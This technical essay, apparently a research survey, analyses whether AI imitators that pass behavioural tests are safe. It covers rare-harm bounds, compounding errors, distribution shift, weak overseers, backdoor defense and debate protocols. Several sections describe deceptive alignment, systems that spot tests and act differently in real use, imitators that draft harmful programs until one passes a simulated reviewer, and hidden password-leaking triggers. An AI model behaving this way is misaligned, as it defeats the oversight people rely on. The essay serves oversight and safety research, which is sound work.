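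Better tests can also appear later. An image watermark designed to be undetectable seemed to pass when its designers trained a neural network to detect it and the network failed. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later presented ways to detect watermarks of this type in both text and images. Under some settings the attacks always succeeded, and one took about four million operations, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. Better settings and a different way of generating keys would make detection harder. The original security proof did not establish how large the scheme's parameters must be in practice, and the failure of one classifier was not enough to determine this.

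An overseer can respond by testing outcomes as well as actions. If the grandmaster never loses to these opponents and the imitator loses 5% of its games, a test that checks whether the player lost has an advantage of 0.05. A designer who requires $\varepsilon$ to be 0.01 will reject the imitator. This works well for chess, where people can play thousands of games and a loss does no harm. It doesn't work for decisions that people can't reverse or whose harm takes ten years to appear, because the overseer gets the result only after the damage is done. For such decisions the overseer needs a way to detect the harm in advance, such as the insight into the imitator's reasoning that Christiano wanted in the MIRI exchange.

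### Whether training would produce a dangerous planner

The argument so far shows that some imitators that pass the tests are dangerous, but not that training would produce one. Krueger's 2019 objection gives a reason to think it might. People plan, so a system that learns to predict their decisions may also learn to plan. It is unlikely to learn exactly the right planning process, and a small error could be dangerous. For example, an imitator of a person who looks a few years ahead might look ahead without limit. It might then seek power or resources, because they are useful for almost any long-term goal. Krueger was quite uncertain about how serious the problem is.

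The two planners can agree on nearly every decision in the training data. Suppose a manager can take $10,000 now or $1,000 a year for as long as the company exists. A planner who looks five years ahead takes the $10,000, and one who looks fifty years ahead takes the yearly payments. But if the training data contains only decisions whose effects end within a week, the two always choose alike, and no test on that data can tell them apart.

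Cohen and Hutter restate the objection as a claim about simplicity: "do X optimally" is often a shorter description than "do X as a human would", so a learner biased towards short descriptions may learn to act optimally instead. They give several replies. A predictor has to explain all its data, and a model that acts like a human in most situations but optimally in a few special ones is more complicated than one that always acts like a human. Nobody could assemble a dataset of only optimal actions, because people can't recognise them. If "optimal" includes taking over the world to make sure of success, no human has ever behaved optimally in any situation, and even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to tell from a planner that behaves this way. An advanced learning algorithm will also probably make any small change to the model that would explain the data better.

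The disagreement depends on how many decisions in the data distinguish the two planners, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that leaving out the time limit makes the description of the planner 20 bits shorter, so the learner starts out favouring the unlimited planner by $2^{20}$, or about a million to one. Suppose also that, on each decision where the planners differ, the limited planner gives the human's choice a probability of 0.5 and the unlimited one gives it 0.001. Each such decision shifts the odds towards the limited planner by a factor of 500. Three of them shift the odds by a factor of 125 million, which overcomes the initial preference. If the data include none, the initial preference remains, however many other decisions the learner sees.

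Cohen and Hutter are therefore persuasive about a planner that would seize control whenever it could, since ordinary records contain many decisions on which it would differ from a person. Their case is weaker for a planner that merely looks fifty years ahead instead of five, because the decisions that reveal the difference are rarer and people make them inconsistently. Their last reply also requires the difference to show up in the training data, because if two planners predict that data equally well, switching from one to the other does not lower the loss.

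Krueger's side also assumes, without proof, that training is more likely to produce an unlimited planner than a limited one. Representing the limit might add almost no length to the explanation, or a network might learn many separate habits instead of one general planner. Nobody has shown that real training weights whole explanations by their length, as the calculation does. Training adjusts the network's parameters step by step, and which model it tends to produce, among those that fit the data equally well, is an empirical question.

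#### A planner that waits

An argument called deceptive alignment, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues about other kinds of training, raises the same difficulty more sharply. Suppose a network contains a planner with its own goal. During training, the planner works out what a human would do and outputs exactly that, so training does not change the goal. No test of its behaviour before release could distinguish it from an honest imitator, but after release it pursues its goal.

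Cohen and Hutter give two reasons why training would not produce this. First, the planner would need goals about what happens after its prediction, and learning to predict does not reward having such goals. Second, the planner's only useful act during training is to approve the output of the part that predicts the human. A fixed "yes" would do that equally well, so further training should gradually remove the planner or put its parameters to better use.

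They hedge the second point because it depends on the network's design. If the planner shares all its parameters with the part that predicts, training can't as easily remove the planner and keep the predictor. They argue that training would still gradually improve the shared parameters for prediction at the planner's expense. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how training changes a network's internals, and the guarantee that an imitator passes behavioural tests cannot support it.

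Neither this rebuttal nor the one to Krueger covers the reinforcement learning that most commercial language models also undergo. Training that rewards results can favour a planner that looks further ahead than any person in the data over one that doesn't, even if both predict the data equally well.

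## Rare events, long runs and situations the tests did not cover

Suppose a pharmacist gives a fatal dose once in a million prescriptions, and an imitator passes every allowed test with ε = 0.01, including one that recognises fatal doses perfectly. The event lemma still allows the imitator to give a fatal dose about once in a hundred prescriptions, 10,000 times as often as the pharmacist.

### Additive and multiplicative bounds

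The lemma is weak here because its bound is additive. If $p$ is the demonstrator's rate of harm and $q$ is the imitator's, the lemma gives $q\le p+\varepsilon$. With a multiplicative bound, $q\le c\,p$ for some constant $c$, events that are rare for the demonstrator stay rare for the imitator, and the imitator never causes an event that the demonstrator never causes. The imitator that asks for help satisfies the multiplicative bound, with $c=1$, for each action it takes on its own.

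A designer can get a similar effect from an additive bound by making ε as small as the probability of the rarest event that matters. ε has to be at most one in a million to keep the imitator from giving fatal doses more than twice as often as the pharmacist. The boosting construction may then take up to $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$, or 250 billion, rounds, and each round needs more than a trillion demonstrations.

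The strict standard does better than its additive bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* uses a lemma that combines the two kinds of bound. For any event,

$$q\le 2p+D_H^2,$$

where $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance between the imitator and the demonstrator. At a distance of 0.01, the imitator causes harm at most twice as often as the demonstrator, plus one time in 10,000. Statistical distance alone would allow an extra one time in 100. In the earlier example, where each candidate model takes a million bits to describe, 14 billion demonstrations achieve this distance. Lowering the extra term to one in a million takes about 1.4 trillion.

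Passing bounded tests doesn't give the same benefit. An imitator could copy the pharmacist perfectly except for one extra fatal dose in every hundred prescriptions, and no test would have an advantage above 0.01. The imitator's squared Hellinger distance from the pharmacist is about 0.01, so the lemma gives no better bound than before.

### Counting trials without a failure

An overseer who doesn't trust the bound can measure the rate of harm directly. If each trial independently causes harm with probability $q$, then $n$ trials in a row are harmless with probability $(1-q)^n$, which drops below 5% once $n$ exceeds about $3/q$. Doctors use the same rule for complications they have never seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues explain in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) that if none of $n$ patients has had a complication, and $n$ is above 30, the upper 95% confidence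 limit for its rate is $3/n$.

To confirm a failure rate below one in a million at 95% confidence, an overseer needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the overseer needs about 4.7 million trials in total. Even a system ten times safer than required has a 26% chance of failing at least once in the first three million trials.

A computer can run and judge three million short exchanges. A person who took a minute to judge each one would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. These figures assume that the judge never misses a harmful act. A judge who misses half of them needs six million exchanges, and one who misses 99% needs 300 million.

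A harm rate of one in a million requests may be too high, because a system that handles 100 million requests a day would cause harm about 100 times a day.

### Swapping in the imitator one step at a time

Many tasks take a long series of actions, and a guarantee for one action has to stretch over all of them. The hybrid argument shows how the errors add up. Let the imitator take the first $j$ actions of a run and the demonstrator take the rest, and write $P_j$ for the probability that the run ends in some harmful event. Then $P_0$ belongs to a run by the demonstrator alone and $P_T$ to one by the imitator alone, and

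$$P_T-P_0=\sum_{j=1}^{T}(P_j-P_{j-1})\le T\varepsilon.$$

Each term compares two runs that differ only in who takes action $j$. The rest of the run serves as a test of that action. The demonstrator finishes the run, and the test outputs 1 if the harm happens. If no such test has an advantage above ε, no term exceeds ε.

Replacing $n$ people one at a time likewise limits the total change to $n\varepsilon$. For the eight billion people in the strong Turing test argument, keeping the total change below 1% requires an $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-12}$. By the rule of three, checking this for one act that a person would never commit takes about 2.4 trillion trials in which that person's copy never commits it.

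For bounded tests, the argument works only if the test can continue the run for up to $T-1$ more steps and then recognise the harm, all within its computing budget. Continuing the run means running both the demonstrator and the surrounding world. There may be no program within that budget that can stand in for a human demonstrator, though an experimenter could ask the actual person to take over.

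When samples are independent, the test does not have to continue a run, but it still needs a way to get the other samples. *Computational Indistinguishability* (1998) proves that for some pairs of sources, an efficient test can tell the sources apart with $k+1$ samples, but no efficient test can do so with $k$. This cannot happen if efficient procedures can generate both sources. It also cannot happen if the tests are circuits, because a designer can build sample data into a circuit.

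#### Which errors add up fastest

With $T=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the limit $T\varepsilon$ is 1, which rules nothing out because statistical distance never exceeds 1. How close an imitator comes to that limit depends on the kind of error it makes. For example, two imitators might each be at a statistical distance of 0.001 from their demonstrators on a single action. One should toss a fair coin but gets heads 50.1% of the time. The other does something once in 1,000 actions that its demonstrator never does.

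| | Slightly biased coin | Act the demonstrator never commits |
|---|---|---|
| Distance on one action | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Distance over 1,000 independent actions | at most 0.032 | 0.63 |
| Actions needed to detect the difference | on the order of a million | about 3,000 |

The normal variation in coin tosses hides the bias, while a single forbidden act is enough to identify the second imitator. *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration* (Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan, 2024) uses the coin to explain why statistical distance is a poor guide to the number of samples a test needs. With unlimited computation, that number is proportional to $1/D_H^2$, where $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance.

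A similar rule has been proved for efficient tests, using the pseudo-Hellinger distance. This is the smallest Hellinger distance between two stand-ins, one for each source, that efficient tests cannot tell from the sources they replace. The number of samples an efficient test needs to tell the two sources apart is proportional to one over the square of this distance, up to small errors and some growth in the size of the test.

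So a rare harm is easier to detect than an equally large shift in ordinary behaviour, if some test recognises it. Its probability also adds up over a run almost as fast as the limit allows. To keep the probability of harm over a thousand-step run below one in a million, the rate per step has to be about one in a billion. Confirming that rate takes three billion steps without harm, or three million complete runs.

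### When the imitator continues from its own mistakes

The limit of $T\varepsilon$ holds only if the imitator is accurate in the situations its own earlier actions lead to. But ordinary training data contains only the situations the demonstrator reached. A careful driver's records may contain no examples of steering back from the edge of the road, so an imitator that drifts there has no example to copy.

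Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that an imitator's total error can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose the imitator makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations that the demonstrator reaches. It has $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and every step after that may go wrong. The extra loss can therefore reach about $T^2\varepsilon$, if the loss per step is at most 1. For 100 steps and $\varepsilon=0.001$, that is 10, whereas $T\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

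*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen, which is adapted here to spelling. A writer uses either British or American spelling throughout. An imitator follows the style of the last word whose spelling differs between the two, but switches by mistake 1% of the time. When it predicts the writer's own text, it gets one such word in 100 wrong. When it continues its own text, a slip leaves it in the wrong style until another slip switches it back, so on average about 29 of the next 100 such words are in the wrong style.

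Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several rounds and let the imitator influence which situations the expert demonstrates. Ross and colleagues turned this into a simpler method called DAgger:

1. Train an imitator on the expert's runs.
2. Let the imitator act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again on all of it, and repeat.

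The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to the length of the task. Let ε now be the error rate in the situations the imitator itself reaches, and let $u$ be the largest extra loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. By the replacement argument, the total extra loss is then at most $uT\varepsilon$. If a driver can always recover from a wrong turn of the wheel within three steps, $u$ is about 3, and the limit for the 100-step task is 0.3.

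For an irreversible mistake, $u$ can be as large as everything at stake, because no expert can repair the damage. DAgger also requires the imitator to reach bad situations during training, so dangerous tasks require a good simulator or someone who can intervene in time.

### Learning from whole runs

Foster, Block and Misra show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that training by log loss avoids the quadratic growth, even without an expert to ask, when one of the candidate models matches the demonstrator exactly.

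Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. Instead of counting wrong steps, the proof asks whether a run contains any disagreement at all. Until the first disagreement, the imitator and the demonstrator are in the same situations. The probability that a run contains a disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, and the demonstrator's records are enough to estimate it. It is at most $4D_H^2$. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and $R$, the imitator falls short of the demonstrator by at most

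$$4R\,D_H^2\le\frac{8R\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates and $n$ the number of demonstrations. The older analysis had an extra factor equal to the length of the run.

In experiments with a simulated walking robot, runs ranged from 50 to 500 steps, and the researchers rescaled the rewards so that longer runs did not count for more. The imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run, either for the robot or in an Atari game. The results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

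The guarantee gets weaker if the model uses separate parameters for each step, because the number of candidates then grows exponentially with the length of the run. It also gets weaker if the demonstrator acts randomly, because the error can then shrink only as $1/\sqrt n$. Reducing the error by a factor of ten then takes a hundred times as many demonstrations instead of ten times as many.

#### When no candidate is exactly right

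The spelling imitator shows what happens when the main assumption fails. If every model in the class slips 1% of the time, log loss has no perfect model to find. Rohatgi and colleagues study this case through the factor $C$ in

$$D_H^2(\text{imitator})\le C\cdot D_H^2(\text{best candidate})+\text{sampling error}.$$

They found that what a learner can achieve for a text of $H$ tokens depends on how much it can compute:

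| Method | Factor $C$ | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Compare candidates in pairs on whole texts | a constant | impractical for large classes |
| Next-token log loss with corrections | about $H$ | efficient for simple models |
| Learn blocks of $K$ tokens at a time, with only two possible tokens | about $H/K$ | polynomial for fixed $K$, but rises steeply with $K$ |

The simple models here are autoregressive linear models, which predict each token from a weighted sum of fixed features. If noisy parities are hard to learn, no efficient algorithm for these models can make $C$ grow much more slowly than every power of $H$. It remains open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve $\sqrt H$, for example.

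Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that every method that adds up separate losses for each token amplifies the error by a factor of order $H$ in the worst case. But in their example, the best candidate's squared distance from the demonstrator is only $2^{-H}$, so the amplified error is still tiny. The result for ordinary log loss is more worrying because it also applies to larger initial errors. In the earlier example of a thousand-token text, the squared distance rises to about 0.1, and the mixed bound then allows a catastrophe in about 10% of runs even if the demonstrator never causes one.

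The hardness result doesn't apply if the learner has access to the probabilities the demonstrator assigned to each action. A company that trains a small model to copy a larger one has these probabilities, but human writers cannot supply them.

Researchers can check whether errors compound in a particular system by running it for longer and longer stretches and measuring its errors in the situations it reaches. If the errors grow more than proportionally with the length of the run, the imitator's own actions are probably leading it into harder situations. Cao, Valiant and Liang found that long model outputs grow more random, which is evidence that errors compound in practice, at least for this property of text.

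### Passing the test and then acting differently

So far the test trials have come from the same kinds of situations as real use. A system that can recognise a test could behave well during it and do harm afterwards.

In the discussion under *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, the post's author replied that such a system fails the test by definition. On this view the criterion is a mathematical property, like a building's centre of mass, and is real even if nobody knows how to measure it.

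One reader answered that a test is "something you do before it matters". If an applicant passes a bank's trustworthiness test, gets the job and steals everything within reach, it would be odd to say they had failed the test. The reader then supposed that the bank had advertised both at a community college and on a forum for con artists who are superb actors. If con artists pass as often as honest students, a pass doesn't change the odds that the applicant is honest. The bank would do better to avoid attracting con artists, which for an AI system means choosing a training process unlikely to produce a deceiver.

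The reader's point matters more to an overseer, who has only the evidence collected so far when deciding whether to release a system. The author also suggested looking for the smallest model that mimics the person, since a minimal model would have no spare capacity for exotic behaviour. The argument then depends less on test results than on which model training produces among those that fit the data equally well, and behavioural tests alone cannot settle that.

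A simple inequality shows how much a test result can establish. Suppose that no situation is more than $r$ times as common in use as in testing, and that the system behaves the same way whenever it faces the same situation. Then

$$q_{\text{use}}\le r\,q_{\text{test}}.$$

Suppose some sign of real use, such as a payment that goes through, appears in 1% of real situations but only one in a million test situations, so $r$ is 10,000. Three million clean trials show that $q_{\text{test}}$ is below one in a million, but $q_{\text{use}}$ could still be as high as 1%. Only about three of the trials would have contained the sign, so a system that did harm every time the sign appeared would still have a 5% chance of a clean record. If the sign never appears in testing, $r$ is infinite and the trials give no evidence about what the system does when it appears.

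Overseers could look for signs that distinguish tests from real use by training a classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier succeeds, the system might be able to do the same, but a more capable system might succeed even where the classifier fails. Overseers can avoid much of this problem by making unannounced checks on randomly chosen decisions from real use. These checks can prevent harm only if the overseer can judge an action before it takes effect.

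### What carries over to a new population

Sometimes the situations change for an innocent reason, as when a hospital adopts a survival program that another hospital developed. Here multiaccuracy can help. Let $w(x)$ be the number of times more common patients of type $x$ are in the new hospital than in the old one. If patients of the same type have the same chance of survival in both places, the average error of a predictor $p$ in the new hospital is

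$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[Y-p(X)]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\bigl[w(X)\,(Y-p(X))\bigr].$$

If the designer included $w$ in the class of test functions, multiaccuracy keeps the right-hand side small. The average prediction will then be nearly right in the new hospital, even though the designer had no data from there. Kim, Kern and colleagues used this fact in *Universal adaptability* (2022) to build one predictor for many populations. They call the condition multicalibration but note that their version is the weaker one, multiaccuracy. If the class contains only an approximation to $w$, a worse approximation allows a larger error.

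The usual alternative is to reweight the original data separately for each new population. Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches on 15-year death rates in two US health surveys. The rate was 27.7% in the survey they trained on and 17.6% in the target survey, so using the first figure for the target population gives an error of 10.1 percentage points. The error was 2.4 points with reweighting, 1.1 with an ordinary machine learning model, and 0.5 with the same model corrected for multiaccuracy. But for people aged 18 to 24, whose true rate was 2.2%, the corrected model was off by 1.8 points.

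A second experiment found that the correction worked less well when the class didn't fit the change. The researchers estimated how many people had voted in the 2014 US midterm election while making the target population less and less like the original one. A model corrected with decision trees did well when a decision tree had generated the change but made considerable errors when a logistic formula had.

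The guarantee also weakens as the two hospitals' patient populations differ more. The earlier tests used functions between −1 and 1, but $w$ can be as large as $r$, so an error of ε in the old hospital can become $r\varepsilon$ in the new one. If patients over 75 are three times as common in the new hospital, an error of 0.01 may grow to 0.03. There is no guarantee for a type of patient that the old hospital never saw. There is also none if the new hospital has better surgeons, because the same patient then has a different chance of survival.

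The new hospital can check these conditions with a modest amount of its own data. From the outcomes of 400 randomly chosen patients, it can estimate the average survival rate to within about five percentage points, and so detect a large error in the average prediction. It would learn almost nothing from those outcomes about a fatal mistake that the program makes once in a million patients.

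## When the imitator has more computing power than its overseers

An imitator that passes a set of tests usually has to be larger than any of them. With an ε of 0.1, the boosting construction can use up to 50 copies of the tests. Much of this growth is unavoidable: Dwork and Tankala describe an earlier proof that an imitator using the tests only as black boxes has to run them a number of times proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Cryptographers work with much smaller values of ε. For a one-bit answer and an ε of $2^{-60}$, the bound in *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited* (2015) allows an imitator about $2^{125}$ times as large as its tests, ignoring constants.

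An imitator with more computing power than its overseer can run a copy of the overseer's test. Suppose a reviewer catches 99% of harmful programs, and an imitator can predict the reviewer's verdicts. If the imitator drafts harmful programs until it finds one that would pass, it needs about 100 drafts on average, and the reviewer catches none of the programs it submits. The miss rate $m$ in the earlier bound $q\le(p+f+\varepsilon)/(1-m)$ then rises from 1% to 100%, so the bound no longer limits $q$. The boosting construction doesn't make an imitator behave like this, but training that rewards passing review might.

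### Stronger, equal and weaker overseers

Suppose an imitator writes a program that leaks passwords when someone types in a particular 12-digit number. Choosing the number takes almost no computation, but an overseer who can only run the program needs about 500 billion tries on average to find it.

An overseer with far more computing power than the imitator can try all trillion numbers. But the imitator could just as easily have picked a 40-digit number, which nobody could find by running the program on every candidate. Extra computing power doesn't expose every difference, since a small generator can fool much larger discriminators. It helps most when the overseer can work out the right answer independently and compare it with the imitator's.

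Equal computing power is enough for the discriminator in Taylor's argument because it sees the imitator's internal states and can follow how the imitator chooses the number. A discriminator that sees only the finished program needs more computing power than the imitator, because finding the number takes billions of steps and hiding it takes only one.

A weaker overseer can still check an answer that is easier to verify than to find, such as a factorization, but there is usually no quick way to check a claim that a program contains no hidden trigger. To judge such claims, the overseer needs better access to the imitator or help from another system.

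### What more access buys and what it costs

Of the four levels of access that Dwork and colleagues define, the first two, samples and predictions, cost the imitator little. Its size stays at $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ for tests of size $s$. If each test may also make $q$ queries to the imitator, the bound becomes

$$s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}.$$

The exponent comes from the boosting rounds. Each round adds a test to the imitator, and the new circuit has to answer that test's $q$ queries with $q$ copies of the imitator built so far, so the size grows by a factor of about $q$ per round. When ε is 0.1, there can be 25 rounds. Ignoring constants, the imitator can then be $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, times as large as the tests if each test makes two queries, and $10^{25}$ times as large if each makes ten.

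Tests that read the imitator's code have to grow with it, because a longer program takes longer to read. For situations of $d$ bits, the bound on the imitator's size is $d^{2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$. If the tests can be as large as the square of the code's length, 25 rounds can square the imitator's size 25 times, raising it to a power of about 34 million. Neither bound depends on the demonstrator's complexity. Dwork and Tankala point out that their supersimulators were already implicit in this construction, since a test that reads the whole imitator has to be larger than the imitator.

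#### Why queries make tests so much stronger

Dwork and colleagues also give evidence that some of this overhead is unavoidable. To see why, suppose a chess demonstrator says whether White can force checkmate within $j$ moves, for many positions and values of $j$. For $j=1$, a small test can check the answer by trying every move. For $j=2$, it can go through the 900 or so combinations of White's move and Black's reply, and query the imitator on which of the resulting positions are mates in one. An imitator that has passed the first test will answer these queries correctly.

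The next test uses the answers for $j=2$ to check those for $j=3$, and so on. Checking a mate in ten takes about 900 queries, while a plain search would cover about $10^{28}$ lines of play. An imitator that passes all ten tests must be able to recognise a mate in ten, although none of the tests could identify one without the imitator's answers.

A real imitator may sometimes be wrong, so the proof needs problems where a test can correct occasional errors by asking related questions. One such problem is counting $k$-cliques, which are groups of $k$ points in a network that are all connected to each other. Suppose counting them in a network of $n$ points takes at least about $n^{\alpha k}$ steps, for some fixed $\alpha$. Then, with ε at $1/(100k)$, there is a demonstrator and a set of tests such that the tests take about $n^3$ steps and make about $n$ queries, but any imitator that passes them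 needs nearly $n^{\alpha k}$ steps. A larger $k$ makes the imitator's task harder without making the tests slower.

Nobody has proved this assumption about counting cliques. A second result needs only the milder assumption that BPP ≠ PSPACE, which means that some problems solvable with polynomial memory can't be solved in polynomial time, even with random choices. If so, there are fast tests that no polynomial-time imitator of a certain demonstrator can pass. However, ε has to be much smaller, and generating the situations may take exponential time. Both results extend to tests with code access, because such a test can run the code.

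Dwork and colleagues conclude that people who audit risk scores, such as those that American courts use, should at least be able to query the program. With the same amount of computation, they can then run much stronger tests than they could on past predictions alone. The chess example also shows that weak overseers can check answers they could never find themselves. But they need a test for every step of the ladder, and the imitator has to answer an auditor the same way it answers everyone else. A developer may also find that no imitator it has the resources to build passes, and then has to accept weaker tests or a larger ε.

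### Learning as a defence against hidden behaviour

An overseer who can't find a trigger in advance might still notice when someone uses it. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) studies this as a game. An attacker picks a function, receives a random input to use as the trigger, and then changes the function's answer on the trigger and on at most a tiny fraction of other inputs. The defender gets either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the code and see the function's answers on random inputs.

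If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defender can protect that class. The defender trains fresh copies of the suspect function on random examples and has them vote on the answer for a given input. If the attacker changed one answer in a million and each copy learns from 200,000 examples, a copy has at most a 20% chance of seeing a changed answer. Most copies therefore learn the original function, so their vote disagrees with the suspect function on any input whose answer the attacker changed.

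The converse is false. Christiano and colleagues construct a class that an efficient defender can protect but no efficient algorithm can learn, in a model where every program can consult a shared random function. Defending is also faster than any learning algorithm could be for a more natural class, decision trees with uniformly random inputs. The defender follows the suspect input through the tree once and rejects it if the path is unusually long.

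Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general circuits of polynomial size. An attacker can obfuscate the code so that no efficient defender can recognise the special case, even when looking at both the code and the trigger. A defender who had the key from which the attacker built the function could recognise it easily. This supports Taylor's demand for access to more than the finished product.

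Christiano and colleagues are interested in this game as a model of deceptive alignment, but they point out that it fails in one respect. In the game, the attacker must handle a random trigger, while a trained model's hidden behaviour would depend on its architecture and training data. A defender who trains fresh copies might therefore reproduce the behaviour they are looking for.

### Prover-estimator debate

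A weak overseer can also set two strong systems against each other. In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two systems argue about an answer and split it into smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. But a dishonest debater can split an easy question into hard ones. Suppose $x$ is the product of two huge primes, and a debater claims that $x$ is prime. The debater divides the possible factors up to $\sqrt x$ into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that $x$ isn't prime, so one of the ten claims must be false, but neither debater can tell which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

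Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask the second debater to find the flaw. One system, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, only gives probabilities:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives its own probability for "yes", and the prover earns a small reward that is larger when the two agree.
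2. The prover states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The referee draws a combination at random from these probabilities and applies an agreed rule, such as a majority vote, to get a verdict on the claim. The prover gains if the verdict is off from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it is off in the other direction. The estimator's payoff is the opposite.
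5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the debate continues with the estimator's probability for it.
6. After $d$ rounds, a person judges one small claim, and the same kind of reward compares that judgement with the estimator's probability.

In the prime example, the estimator can answer that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so its average gain is zero.

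This is outcome indistinguishability with the roles rearranged, so that the estimator is the imitator, the true answers are its demonstrator, and the prover is the test. As long as the prover can't distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth, it can't find a subclaim where the estimator is wrong in a predictable direction.

#### What honest and dishonest provers can earn

The main theorem has two parts. Both use a number $\rho$ that measures how sensitive an argument is to errors in its subclaims. Completeness concerns an honest prover who can solve every subclaim and whose argument has a sensitivity of at most $\rho$. Such a prover earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, however much computing power the estimator has. Soundness means that for every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most

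$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where a smaller $\eta$ requires a larger estimator.

Suppose each claim rests on three pieces of evidence, all true, and a majority decides. Then $\rho$ is 1.5. With three rounds, an honest prover earns at least $1/1.5^4$, or about 0.198. A prover that answers 20% of the questions wrongly earns at most $0.158 + \eta$. If $\eta$ is 0.01, that is 0.168, so the honest prover earns more and training should favour honesty.

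For questions of $n$ bits, the estimator needs $O(q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2)$ gates, each of which may run the prover once. In this example, with $n=1{,}000$, that is about 140 billion gates, ignoring constants. With ten subclaims per round instead of three, the factor $2^{3q}$ alone is about a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the effort comparable to the prover's. It is comparable in the sense that it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the subclaims, so the estimator never has to factor $x$, but it could still be too large a multiple of the prover's effort to be practical.

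The proof shows that a suitable estimator of this size exists, but training would still have to find it. It builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting whatever errors in the probabilities the prover can still detect, and each correction requires the true answers. Because the right estimator depends on the prover, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover.

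#### Arguments that depend on every step

A dishonest estimator can also try to defeat an honest prover. If a correct proof has 99 steps, all of which must hold, the estimator can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that each has a 1/99 chance of being wrong. It then rejects the whole proof while being only about 1% off on any single step, so the prover has very little to win by picking one.

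The stability condition excludes arguments like this. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's probability is off by at most $e$, the probability of a wrong conclusion is at most $\rho e$, however the errors occur together. The 99-step proof has a $\rho$ of 99. With three true pieces of evidence and a majority vote, an estimator that is sure the conclusion is false must give at least one piece at least a 2/3 chance of being false. The rewards also grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round, enough to offset the shrinking error.

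The earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and corrected it by using each subclaim's own probability, as above. They then became coauthors on the July 2026 version.

Only completeness requires stability. A prover without a stable argument loses even when it is right, so the protocol rejects some true claims but does not reward false ones. This is the safer way to fail, but requiring stability is a serious restriction because many claims about safety need every part to hold. For example, "this program has no hidden flaw" normally means that none of its functions has one. With 1,000 functions, $\rho$ is 1,000. The prover would need redundant evidence, such as overlapping tests, so that the conclusion does not depend on any single piece. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues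 suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check.

### Sampling subclaims instead of estimating them

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator with an opponent whose task is simpler. The prover splits the claim into subclaims and states which are true. The opponent then either shows that the argument is too sensitive, in which case the prover loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. A person judges the last subclaim, and the prover loses if its answer was wrong.

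Suppose the prover claims that 66 of 99 published papers support a conclusion and that a majority is enough. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance, about 26%, of finding a paper that doesn't. If the prover claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim could change the result, and the chance of finding it drops to 2%. The opponent can then object that the argument is too sensitive.

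For other rules, the opponent solves a linear program to minimize the sum of weights $t_i\ge0$, one for each subclaim $i$. Every set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The minimum sum is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the $\rho$ of the stability condition. The opponent then picks subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If the prover's conclusion is wrong, the prover's false subclaims form one of these sets, so the opponent picks a false one with probability at least $1/\rho$.

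Over $d$ rounds, the opponent catches a false answer with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho=4$ and three rounds, this bound is 1 in 64, so about 290 debates are enough to catch the false answer with 99% probability. Each debate needs one human judgement. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, the full tree has about 970,000 claims at the bottom.

This is a better guarantee for a weak overseer. It holds for each question, while prover-estimator debate guarantees only that the prover does badly on average if it answers wrongly. Honest play is also the best strategy for either side, whatever the other does. The opponent doesn't have to know or estimate which subclaims are false, so its work depends on the structure of the argument and not on the prover's power. The prover still has to find a stable argument and solve its subclaims.

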